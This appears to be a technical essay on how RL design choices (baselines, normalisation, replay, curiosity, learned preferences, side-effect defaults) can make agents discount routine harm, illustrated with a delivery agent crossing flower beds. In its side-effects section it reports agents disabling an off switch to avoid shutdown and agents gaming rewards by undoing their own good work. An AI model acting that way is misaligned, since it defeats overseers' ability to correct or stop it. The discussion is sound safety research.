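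Suppose the delivery agent samples eight trips from the same fork and all eight take the shortcut. Every reward equals the average of 6, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If one of the eight goes the long way and earns 7, the average is 6.125. That trip has an advantage of +0.875, and the other seven have −0.125 each, so training now correctly favours the long way.

Strictly speaking, this baseline does depend on the action, because the average includes each trip's own reward. This dependence is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that leaving a trip's own reward out of its baseline would only multiply every advantage by the same constant (8/7 for a group of eight).

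In the all-shortcut group, an agent that does the same predictable damage every time gets no signal to stop, because the group baseline hides any harm that all the runs share, whether or not the agent expected it. Suppose somebody plants rare orchids overnight, and each of the eight trips unexpectedly does damage of 40. Every reward is now −30, so the average is −30 and every advantage is still zero. An agent that compared rewards with its own past experience would have had an error of −36.

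This is a failure to explore, because the agent never tries the long way and so can't find out that it is better. To distinguish this from a discount on harm, an experimenter could force one of the eight trips to go the long way. That trip would get an advantage of +0.875 if the damage had full weight. If *w* were 0.5, the shortcut would score 8 and the forced trip would get −0.875.

The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more consistent. If it takes the long way with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both routes is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸. This is 57% when q is 10%, but less than 8% when q is 1%. As long as training uses every group and only subtracts the average, the rare mixed groups still push the policy in the right direction on average, but slowly. Looking only at the mixed groups causes a bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that estimates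 from these groups of how good a correct answer is are too low on difficult prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. In a training run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.8% of training steps, with the share rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) considers this useful because training automatically concentrates on problems the model sometimes gets right. That seems reasonable for problems the model always solves, but less reassuring for problems it always fails. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes that the usual measures of training progress can look stable while the updates stop having any effect.

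The same thing happens when the reward is for avoiding harm. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful requests, with a reward that depended only on whether an answer was safe. In half of the groups of eight, every answer was unsafe, so all the advantages were zero, as they would have been if every answer had been safe. Adding a bonus for variety may not solve this, because it doesn't favor safe answers over unsafe ones. On the hardest requests, the models' unsafe answers became more varied during training but stayed frequent.

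Chen and colleagues also tried three existing remedies for groups with identical rewards on Qwen3-8B, an open model. Ordinary GRPO reduced the error rate, averaged over harmful answers and needless refusals, from 19.6% to 15.5%, and none of the three remedies did better. Their own method reduced it to 1.9%. It shows the model safe answers that the model didn't produce itself, which should help if the problem is a lack of exploration. But it also changes the reward and discards the less informative answers, and without the safe examples it still reduced the error rate to 4.7%. So the missing examples explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which studies agents that use software tools, instead creates contrast by telling the model to aim for different levels of reward in different runs.

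### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's other step, dividing by the standard deviation, changes which prompts matter most. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, observed that prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model get extra weight, because their rewards vary little and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the differences. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates this effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If a model succeeds with probability p, a small improvement counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest when p is one half. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the example of a group that splits seven to one. In such a group, the division multiplies the delivery agent's advantages by about 3, compared with 2 in a group that splits evenly. Liu and colleagues propose leaving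 out the division.

Within a group, the division does not change *w*, because it scales pay and damage by the same factor. Between groups, it removes information about how serious a harm is. For example, suppose half the trips at each of two forks use the shortcut. The first shortcut does damage of 4 and is worse than the long way by 1, while the second does damage of 40 and is worse by 37. After the division, the advantages at both forks are +1 and −1, so the agent is pushed equally hard to avoid each shortcut. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the same loss of information in groups of two answers, where total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

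They normalise each kind of reward separately and add the results, which can change the weight on harm within a group. In the delivery example, pay differs by 3 between the routes and damage differs by 4. Separate normalisation rescales both differences to the same size. If the two parts have equal weights, they cancel, and all eight advantages are zero even when one trip went the long way. One unit of damage now counts for three quarters of a unit of pay, so *w* is 0.75, which makes the agent indifferent between the routes. If the damage were 40, *w* would be 0.075 and the agent would again be indifferent. For a choice between two routes, the method can therefore discard the size of the harm completely. *BalCapRL* (2026) notes more generally that, after separate normalisation, answers with equal total reward can have different advantages.

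The discount here depends on how much damage varies within the group compared with pay, not on how well the agent predicts damage. If damage varies less than pay, separate normalisation gives each unit of damage more weight. With damage of 1 instead of 4, *w* would be 3.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, nevertheless argue for separate normalisation when a penalty has to adapt during training to keep violations under a limit. They prove that when rewards and penalties are added before normalising, each standardised part counts in proportion to its weight times its spread. They regard this as a distortion, but whether it is one depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. If a designer wants one unit of damage to cancel one unit of reward, normalising the sum preserves that trade-off within each group, while normalising separately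 doesn't.

Their experiments show that either method can give safety more weight in practice. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When the program normalised the sum, a penalty weight of just 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely, while separate normalisation gave a more gradual response. The small weight probably had such a large effect because in some groups every run reached the goal, so their rewards differed only by the lava penalty, and the division scaled that small difference up to full size.

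The result was the opposite for a model that planned routes for cars. Its plans initially stayed on the drivable part of the road in 78.9% of real scenes. Girgis and colleagues then trained it with four rewards, with 80% of the total weight on staying on the road. The figure still fell, to 64.3% when they normalised the sum of the rewards and to 76.5% when they normalised each reward separately. Progress along the route improved in both cases.

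Liu, Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers below a certain length. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model wrote overlong answers, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. They think this is because keeping answers short was much easier to learn than getting them right. If avoiding damage is harder to learn than finishing a delivery, the weight a designer sets in the reward may be a poor guide to the *w* the agent has after training.

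### Subtracting an average rate

Some agents never finish their task. A program that manages a queue of jobs, for example, may run indefinitely, and it makes sense to judge it by its average reward per step. Average-reward methods estimate this average, r̄, and subtract it from every reward, which turns the temporal-difference error into

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

If an agent does damage of 2 at every step, subtracting its average reward also subtracts that damage at every step, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Damage that is the same under every policy lowers each policy's average by 2. Damage that depends on the policy affects the averages the agent is trying to raise. Suppose the delivery agent works forever and each trip counts as one step. If it always takes the shortcut, its average reward is 6. When it tries the long way, it gets 7 − 6 = +1, which is a reason to switch.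 Once it has switched, its average rises to 7, and a trip by the shortcut gets 6 − 7 = −1.

Naik, Wan and colleagues show in *Reward Centering* (2024) that subtracting the average reward can make differences between actions easier to learn. In one example, an agent moves round three states and gets a reward of 3 once per lap. With γ at 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so an error that is small relative to the values could be larger than the differences between them. After subtracting the average reward of 1, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The researchers also made several versions of a queueing task by adding a different constant, between −8 and 8, to all the rewards. A standard learning method behaved quite differently across the versions, but much the same in all of them once the average was subtracted. Even a wrong estimate of the average only shifts all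 the values by an equal amount. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) extended the tests to simulated robots and Atari games.

The argument fails for tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If it subtracts the average of −1, every step is worth zero and all policies look equally good. A delivery van that does damage of 1 for every minute its engine runs would have the same problem. A three-minute route does damage of 3 and a nine-minute route does damage of 9, but after the subtraction both score zero. The harm per minute is constant, but the total depends on how many minutes the agent's chosen route takes. An ordinary baseline avoids this because it is subtracted only once, from the total for the trip. With a baseline of −6, the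 quick route scores +3 and the slow one −3.

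## Learning systems that attend mainly to surprises

Subtracting an expected reward changes how an agent scores a trip. Other learning systems use surprise to decide which trips to rehearse, what to store in memory or where to go next. Most can affect only what the agent knows about a harm or how much it gains by causing one. But some let experience shape the agent's preferences, and these can reduce how much weight the agent gives to harm itself.

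### Rehearsing surprising events

Many agents store past steps and train on them repeatedly, a method called experience replay. The simplest version picks stored steps at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead favoured steps with large prediction errors. Each step i has a priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where δᵢ is the temporal-difference error from the last time the agent trained on that step and ε is a small constant. The chance of picking the step is

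P(i) = pᵢᵃ / Σₖ pₖᵃ

The exponent a controls how strongly the method favours surprises. At 0, every step is equally likely to be replayed. Schaul and colleagues chose 0.6 for this version, and their agents learned Atari games about twice as fast as agents that replayed steps at random. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to language models.

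When the delivery agent fully predicts the damage to the flower beds, the crossing has an error of 0 and a priority of ε. If ε is 0.01 and the other steps in memory have errors of about 1, the agent rehearses the crossing about one-sixteenth as often as each of the others. In the Atari experiments, the memory held the latest million steps, and agents trained on each step an average of eight times before it dropped out. New steps enter with the highest priority, so the agent would soon train on the crossing once. After that, it would train on the crossing an average of 0.5 more times, so it usually wouldn't train on it again.

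Favouring surprises can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the shortcut does damage of 4 on nine trips in ten and none on the tenth, when the ground is frozen. The average damage is 3.6. If a is 1 and ε is negligible, the agent's estimate settles at 3, because nine errors of 1 then balance a single error of 3 that the agent rehearses three times as often as each of the others. The shortcut therefore scores 7, the same as the long way, instead of 6.4. The agent overestimates harm that is rare and serious. If the shortcut does damage of 40 on one trip in ten and none on the rest, the average is 4 but the estimate settles at 10.

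Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) prove the general result behind this arithmetic in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*. Training on squared errors while favouring surprises is equivalent to picking steps at random and penalising the cube of each error. Schaul and colleagues correct the bias by shrinking the updates from steps that the agent picks often, partially at first and fully at the end of training. Without this correction, an agent would underrate both harms and benefits that almost always happen.

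### Whether forgetting corrects itself

If the agent stored a separate value for each route, it could safely stop rehearsing the crossing, because the shortcut's value would not change. But a neural network stores all its values in the same weights, so training on other steps can change the shortcut's value. Suppose it drifts from 6 to 8. The next time the agent trains on the crossing, it gets an error of −2, which raises the step's priority and leads to more rehearsal. So if the agent returns to the crossing, the added rehearsal corrects the value.

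The priority in memory is out of date because the program recalculates it only when the agent trains on that step. It therefore stays near zero however far the value has drifted. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of outdated priorities on a curve-fitting task and on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to climb a hill. Learning went significantly better when the program refreshed every priority after each update, though neither task involved a forgotten harm. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the priority of steps that the agent hasn't rehearsed for a while, which would guarantee that it eventually returns to each one.

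An agent that still takes the shortcut also stores a new, high-priority record of the damage on every trip. Once it learns to avoid the shortcut, it stores no new records of the damage, and the old ones eventually drop out of memory. If its estimate of the damage then fades, it may have to cross the flower beds again to relearn it.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports this cycle in a simple game. A player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stay away from the edge. After more training, it began moving uphill wherever it was, and fell again. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to hit them.

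These agents picked memories to rehearse at random, so an agent can forget catastrophes without favouring surprises. Rehearsing catastrophes more often didn't help either, which suggests that lack of rehearsal was only part of the problem. Adding a second network did help. It was trained on a permanent store of dangerous situations to predict how likely a catastrophe was within the next few steps. The researchers subtracted a penalty based on this prediction, and the agents stopped falling within 14 runs.

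*Trial without Error* (2017) reports a similar failure. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action. Afterwards the agent could act freely but was penalised for catastrophes. It mostly avoided them, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, an agent whose catastrophic actions were still blocked attempted about one per hundred episodes, and the rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off. In both studies, agents repeated harms that their rewards penalised, probably because their forecasts got worse, which would leave *w* unchanged.

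### Memories that write down surprises

Some language models use surprise to select what to store in memory as they process text. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines two kinds of memory. Attention, the usual way a language model relates pieces of text to each other, handles recent text. A small neural network stores older material and keeps learning during use.

For each new piece of text, the model computes a key and a value, which work like a label and its contents. It measures how badly the memory predicts the contents from the label, and takes the gradient of the squared error, meaning the direction and size of the change that would affect the error most. This gradient is its measure of surprise. The memory then changes as follows:

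update = η × previous update − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + update

Here θ sets how much of the new surprise to write to memory, η sets how much earlier surprise to carry over, and g sets how much to forget. All three can vary with the text. Behrouz and colleagues included the carry-over because important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself.

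Suppose the memory is a single number for the damage on the shortcut. Without carry-over or forgetting, it behaves like the delivery agent's stored value, so each report of 4 damage changes it less than the one before. With forgetting, it settles below 4, at 3.33 if θ is 0.25 and g is 0.1. This underestimates the damage, but the same forgetting would lower a pay of 10 to 8.33, so the agent would still prefer the long way.

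The memory could more easily fail to record how often the damage happened. Once it predicts the damage well, further reports change it very little. A model reading a log of deliveries might retain that the shortcut damages flowers but not that it has done so a hundred times, which matters if the flowers can recover from ten crossings but not from a hundred. This is an inference from the update rule, and the model might learn in training to keep a count. An odd spelling could also cause a larger change to the memory than a familiar description of serious harm, because the size of the change depends on surprise rather than severity.

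Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on language modelling, commonsense reasoning, DNA, time series and finding facts hidden in long texts. None of these tasks measures whether the memory retains routine harms. Finding a hidden fact is a particularly poor test of this if the fact stands out from the surrounding text.

*ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of a single input, because an event can be memorable without being surprising throughout. This might help the memory retain a routine harm that occurs during an unusual episode, but probably not one that occurs on an ordinary day. The details may vary between versions of these systems. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the original, Behrouz and colleagues released no code and left several design choices unclear.

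### Rewards for surprise

Designers sometimes reward an agent for surprise itself, to make it explore when other rewards are hard to find. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, define curiosity as an agent's error in predicting the consequences of its own actions. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

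r = −log p(what the agent observes next | what it observes now, its action)

If the delivery agent thinks there is a 50% chance that crossing will flatten the flowers, it gets a reward of 0.69 when that happens. If it is 99% sure, the reward is 0.01. The agent is therefore attracted to harms it hasn't learned to predict and indifferent to those it has learned to predict.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and simulations with this reward alone. They write that death is "just another transition" to such an agent. The agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The same reward would have encouraged dying if it had led to a new level.

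A reward for surprise alone does not count the harm, but designers can also add a curiosity bonus to a reward that counts the damage in full. Suppose the shortcut has a bonus of 2 at first and the long way, which the agent knows well, has none. The agent takes the shortcut because it scores 8 and the long way scores 7. The bonus fades as the shortcut becomes familiar, and once it falls below 1 the agent goes the long way. This is the reverse of a discount on expected harm, because the bonus offsets the damage most when the damage is new.

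*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar attraction to danger. The agent received the game's rewards plus a bonus for unfamiliar scenes. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that these situations stayed unfamiliar because they were hard to reach.

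An agent's attraction to a harm might never fade if the result is random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how agents rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching random static, which they can never learn to predict. Breaking flowerpots could have the same effect if each one shatters differently. One early remedy was to reward agents only for errors that shrink with experience.

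*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the bonus into a penalty to keep language models from straying too far from familiar outputs. Such a penalty wouldn't discourage a harmful output that was common in the model's training data.

### Rewards for familiarity

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) goes further and rewards agents for reaching familiar situations. The reward is the logarithm of a situation's probability, which the agent estimates from what it has seen so far in the episode. If nine of its last ten trips flattened the flowers, another such trip earns log 0.9, or about −0.1, while a trip that spares them earns log 0.1, or about −2.3. Adding this to the ordinary scores gives the shortcut 5.9 and the long way 4.7. The damage still counts in full, but the familiarity reward is 2.2 higher for the shortcut, which outweighs the long way's advantage of 1 in the ordinary scores.

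The experiments mostly suggest the opposite. With no other reward, agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. Harm is disruptive in these environments, so the safest behaviour is also the most predictable. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is usually like this, because unexpected events happen whatever the agent does. The argument is weaker for damage that is part of a routine, such as driving over the same flower beds every morning.

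The agent can also anticipate that its choices will change what is familiar. In one task, it had to pass through doors in unfamiliar places to reach a room that its enemies couldn't enter. Similarly, a delivery agent that planned far enough ahead would switch to the long way, because the long way would score 1 more on every trip, while most of the extra surprise would come in the first few.

### Preferences learned from experience

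According to active inference, people feel their own touch less because the brain gives less weight to the senses during movement. The theory also treats preferences as expectations. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines the surprise of an observation o as −log P(o), and the agent chooses actions that should lead to observations with a high P(o). To make the agent seek a goal and avoid a hole, the researchers give the goal a much higher probability than the hole, about 3,000 times as high in their main experiment.

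P is separate from the agent's forecast. An agent can be certain that the shortcut will flatten the flowers and still avoid it because flattened flowers have a low probability under P. A damage of 4 means that intact flowers are about 55 times as probable under P as flattened ones, since e⁴ is about 55. If P is fixed, *w* stays at 1 however often the agent does the damage.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn P by counting what they observed. Suppose the delivery agent starts with a count of 55 for intact flowers and 1 for flattened ones, while its preference for pay stays fixed. Roadworks then close the long way for two trips, so the agent takes the shortcut and the count for flattened flowers rises to 3. The penalty for the damage is now log(55/3), or 2.9, and *w* has fallen to 0.73. When the road reopens, the shortcut scores 7.1 and the long way 7, so the agent keeps driving over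 the flowers and the count for flattened ones keeps rising. After 54 trips over the flowers in total, *w* is 0, and with any further trips the agent comes to prefer flattened flowers to intact ones. An agent with the same forecast but without the first two trips would still go the long way.

The experiments used a frozen lake of nine squares, with a hole in one and a frisbee in another. Agents with fixed preferences for the frisbee and against the hole scored 99.5 out of 100 on average. Agents with only a fixed aversion to the hole never fell in, but they never fetched the frisbee.

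Agents that had to learn their preferences from scratch came to prefer whichever outcome they kept encountering, so some sought the frisbee and others the hole. In another experiment, the agents also had to learn how the lake worked, and after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues describe such an agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

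This shows that an agent can learn to prefer an outcome its designer considers bad. The counting rule implies that experience can also wear away an aversion the agent already has, but the experiments didn't test this because the agents started out indifferent to holes.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tested learned preferences in larger environments. Agents formed confident preferences and stayed in a small area when the environment was fixed, but their preferences remained uncertain and they continued to explore when the researchers kept rearranging it. An agent doing routine work in a stable place would therefore be the most likely to develop a firm preference for the damage it does. The researchers acknowledge that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

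The simplest remedy is to hold the preferences about harm constant. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that designers can also derive preferences from rewards or from expert demonstrations. In the frozen-lake experiments, agents whose preferences came from a fixed reward behaved almost exactly like conventional agents that planned with a model. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) also describes learning preferences from experts. This protects the flowers only if the experts avoid them. Starting with larger counts only delays the problem. Counts of 5,500 and 100 give the same initial weight as 55 and 1, but 174 trips over the flowers would still bring *w* below 0.75.

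### Ranking the routes

Learned preferences are the most direct route to a lower weight on harm, because they change *w*. A familiarity bonus comes next, since it leaves *w* alone but rewards the agent for repeating the damage. Replay and memory come third because they can affect only what the agent knows about the damage. Curiosity comes last because its bonus shrinks as the damage becomes predictable. The strongest evidence that agents actually repeat a penalised harm involves forgetting, but it comes from agents that didn't favour surprising memories.

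| Route, most direct first | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences | Initially indifferent agents came to seek a hole | Repeated damage can wear away an existing aversion |
| Rewards for familiarity | Agents sought stable situations, which usually kept them safe | Agents would keep up damage that had become routine |
| Prioritised replay | Outdated priorities made learning worse | Agents would forget harms they had learned to predict |
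| Surprise-gated memory | Familiar information causes smaller writes | Models would lose count of routine harms |
| Curiosity rewards | An agent kept playing with dangerous objects | The bonus would offset new damage more than familiar damage |

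## Measuring harm against what was expected

Even with fixed preferences, an agent can come to treat its routine damage as harmless if it measures damage against what it usually does. Damage is always a difference between what happened and some other outcome, called the default. The delivery agent's damage of 4 is the difference between flattened flower beds and intact ones. Suppose its designer instead sets the default to whatever the agent usually does. If the agent usually takes the shortcut, flattened flowers are the default, so another trip over them counts as no damage. The shortcut then scores 10 and the long way 7.

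This discount depends on how the measure treats an agent that does less harm than the default. If sparing the flowers earned a credit of 4, the long way would score 11 and still win by 1, because the new default would have added 4 to both routes, much like a policy-gradient baseline that does not depend on the action. The discount appears when the measure stops at zero, so that avoiding the usual damage earns nothing. It gets worse if the measure penalises any departure from the default, good or bad, because the long way then scores 7 − 4 = 3. Research on side effects uses both of these last two measures.

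### Defaults for side effects

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some add a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × d(current state, default state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from the default and β sets the strength of the penalty.

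A simple default is the state of the world when the agent started. This works well if nothing else changes, but otherwise it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. With this default and two of the three distance measures the researchers tried, agents took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change.

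Using inaction from the start as the default avoids this. The program works out what the world would now be like if the agent had never acted, and in that world the customer eats the sushi too. But this default can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the world differs from the default for as long as the vase stays intact. Several versions of the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

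*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a default that resets at every step, so each action is compared with doing nothing from the agent's current state. Rescuing the vase then counts as a change only once, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Starting afresh at each step can leave delayed damage unpenalized. Suppose an agent lights a fuse at step 1 and a shed blows up at step 4, with damage of 40. Through step 3, the shed is standing whether or not the agent lit the fuse, so the penalty at each step is zero. At step 4, the shed blows up even if the agent does nothing at that step, so the explosion is now the default and the penalty is again zero.

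Simulating inaction forward adds the missing damage back to the penalty. At step 1, the program compares two futures, one in which the agent lights the fuse and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The shed blows up only in the first, so the agent receives the full penalty of 40 for lighting the fuse. From step 2 onwards, the shed blows up in both futures, so the agent receives no further penalty.

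Without this simulation, a penalty can miss much of an action's effect, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. They measure an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Suppose the only such goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step, and the agent will shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, even though the agent would shut down if it kept waiting. In their experiments, a version without forward simulation disabled the switch unless the penalty was very strong, while the full version did not disable it.

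The simulation has to run far enough ahead to include delayed harms. Turner and colleagues stopped theirs at the ninth step, so it would have missed any harm that took longer to appear. The formula in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues covers every future step but gives later ones less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, permanent damage that begins 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as the same damage beginning immediately.

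### Damage already under way

Even a perfect simulation gives the agent no reason to put the fuse out. The agent has already received the penalty of 40, and the explosion is now what will happen if it does nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to do so.

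The discount applies to any damage already under way, whoever started it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so *w* for that damage falls from 1 to 0, even if somebody else opened the door. When the agent opened it, this looks very much like a discount on harm that the agent expects from its own actions, because the agent foresees the broken vase and put the vase in danger itself.

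Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the default of inaction from the start. In that imagined world nobody opened the door and the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty. But this default also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent should undo effects that were merely a means to its task, such as an open door, but not effects that were the purpose of the task, such as an unbroken vase. Agents using the existing defaults could not distinguish the two kinds of effect.

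One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, which gives it a reason to leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that this would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would end the reward. They suggest using a causal graph of the task to find the consequences of reaching the goal, and stopping the agent from undoing those consequences but not others. This works for tasks with a clear goal, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks that give a small reward at every step.

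| Default | Penalty for the lit fuse | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 at every step after the explosion | The agent blocks changes made by others |
| Inaction from the start | 40 at every step after the explosion | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Inaction from the present step | 0 | Delayed damage goes uncounted |
| The same, with forward simulation | 40, once, on lighting the fuse | The agent has no reason to put the fuse out |
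| What the agent usually does | 0, if it usually lights fuses | Routine damage goes uncounted |

If harm is measured against either form of inaction, the delivery agent's daily damage never counts as normal. If the agent did nothing at the edge of the flower beds, the flowers would stay standing, so the penalty for crossing is 4 no matter how often the agent has crossed before.

Inaction is a poor default for some tasks. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road. A designer could base the default on the agent's normal driving, but if the agent regularly drives over flower beds, that damage becomes part of the default. A safe policy written by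 an expert would avoid both problems, though Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

Researchers also disagree about what a default is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent safe behaviour. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it only has to filter out events the agent doesn't cause, which may be bad. An agent's own habits serve neither purpose, because they may be unsafe and the agent causes their effects.

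### Harm compared with another action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by asking how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. For a given outcome, harm is the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

over what the default action might have led to, given everything known about the case. The maximum means that only losses count. A separate formula measures benefit.

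They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Overall, 80% of patients survive under either treatment. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived. A program that scores the treatments only by survival will rank them equally, but one that also subtracts a penalty for harm will rank treatment 1 higher.

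Now suppose a hospital has always used treatment 2 and makes it the default, so that treatment 2 has an expected harm of zero. If patients' responses to the two treatments are independent, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 20% of patients die on it and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. A program that subtracts expected harm from the survival rate scores treatment 2 at 0.8 and treatment 1 at 0.64, so it keeps using treatment 2, even though treatment 2 kills some patients and treatment 1 is safer.

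The extra penalty on harm causes this reversal. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. If harm and benefit have equal weight, changing the default therefore moves every action's score by the same amount. Giving harm extra weight makes an agent more careful, but it also means that the choice of default can change which action the agent prefers.

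Richens and colleagues let the default depend on the question being asked. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor gives nothing, the expected harm is 0.3, measured against those guidelines. A passer-by who gives nothing does no harm, because nobody expected them to treat the patient. When a doctor follows guidelines by giving treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, the researchers use no treatment as the default, since the question is whether the drug itself did harm. A person can choose the default case by case, but an automated agent that always uses standard practice would calculate that the doctor who gave treatment 2 did no harm.

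The measure can be very useful when the default is sensible. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, with no drug as the default. A lower dose caused 90% less harm than the dose that was best on average, with only 2% less benefit.

### Harm compared with a level of wellbeing

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. They define an action as harming somebody if it causes them to end up below that level and worse off than an alternative action could have left them. One of their reasons is the case of a doctor who follows guidelines and gives a patient a treatment that causes an allergic reaction. If following guidelines is the default action, the reaction can't count as harm, even though the patient has clearly ended up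 below a reasonable level of health.

The level is also open to dispute. If someone considers giving a friend golf clubs and decides against it, the friend is worse off than they might have been, but few people would call this harm. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, because the friend isn't entitled to expect any. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The researchers don't offer a general rule for choosing the default, and consider this flexibility a strength.

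For routine damage, it matters a lot whether the default is based on what people predict or what they are entitled to. Suppose the gardener's wellbeing is 10 with intact flowers and 6 with flattened ones. With a default of 10, every crossing does harm. But if the default follows the gardener's predictions, a year of seeing the flowers flattened every day could lower it to 6, and another crossing would then do no harm because it wouldn't leave the gardener below the default. The gardener still has a right to intact flower beds even after ceasing to expect them, so a default based on entitlement would stay at 10.

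Richens and colleagues object that this definition classifies some harmless choices as harmful. In one of their cases, an officer could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will do so if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under the definition, the officer's choice is harmful, because we can compare it with an imagined rescue in which the first sharpshooter still holds fire. This is a good objection to how the definition handles causes, but changing that part wouldn't settle which default to use for routine damage.

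### What counts as damage for AI agents

Some recent work on AI agents bases the default on what the user thinks they delegated. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls it a boundary violation when an agent goes beyond that understanding. In one example, a student asked an image program for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. An agent's habits could affect this default only indirectly, since users who get used to an agent deleting files may come to see that as part of what they delegated.

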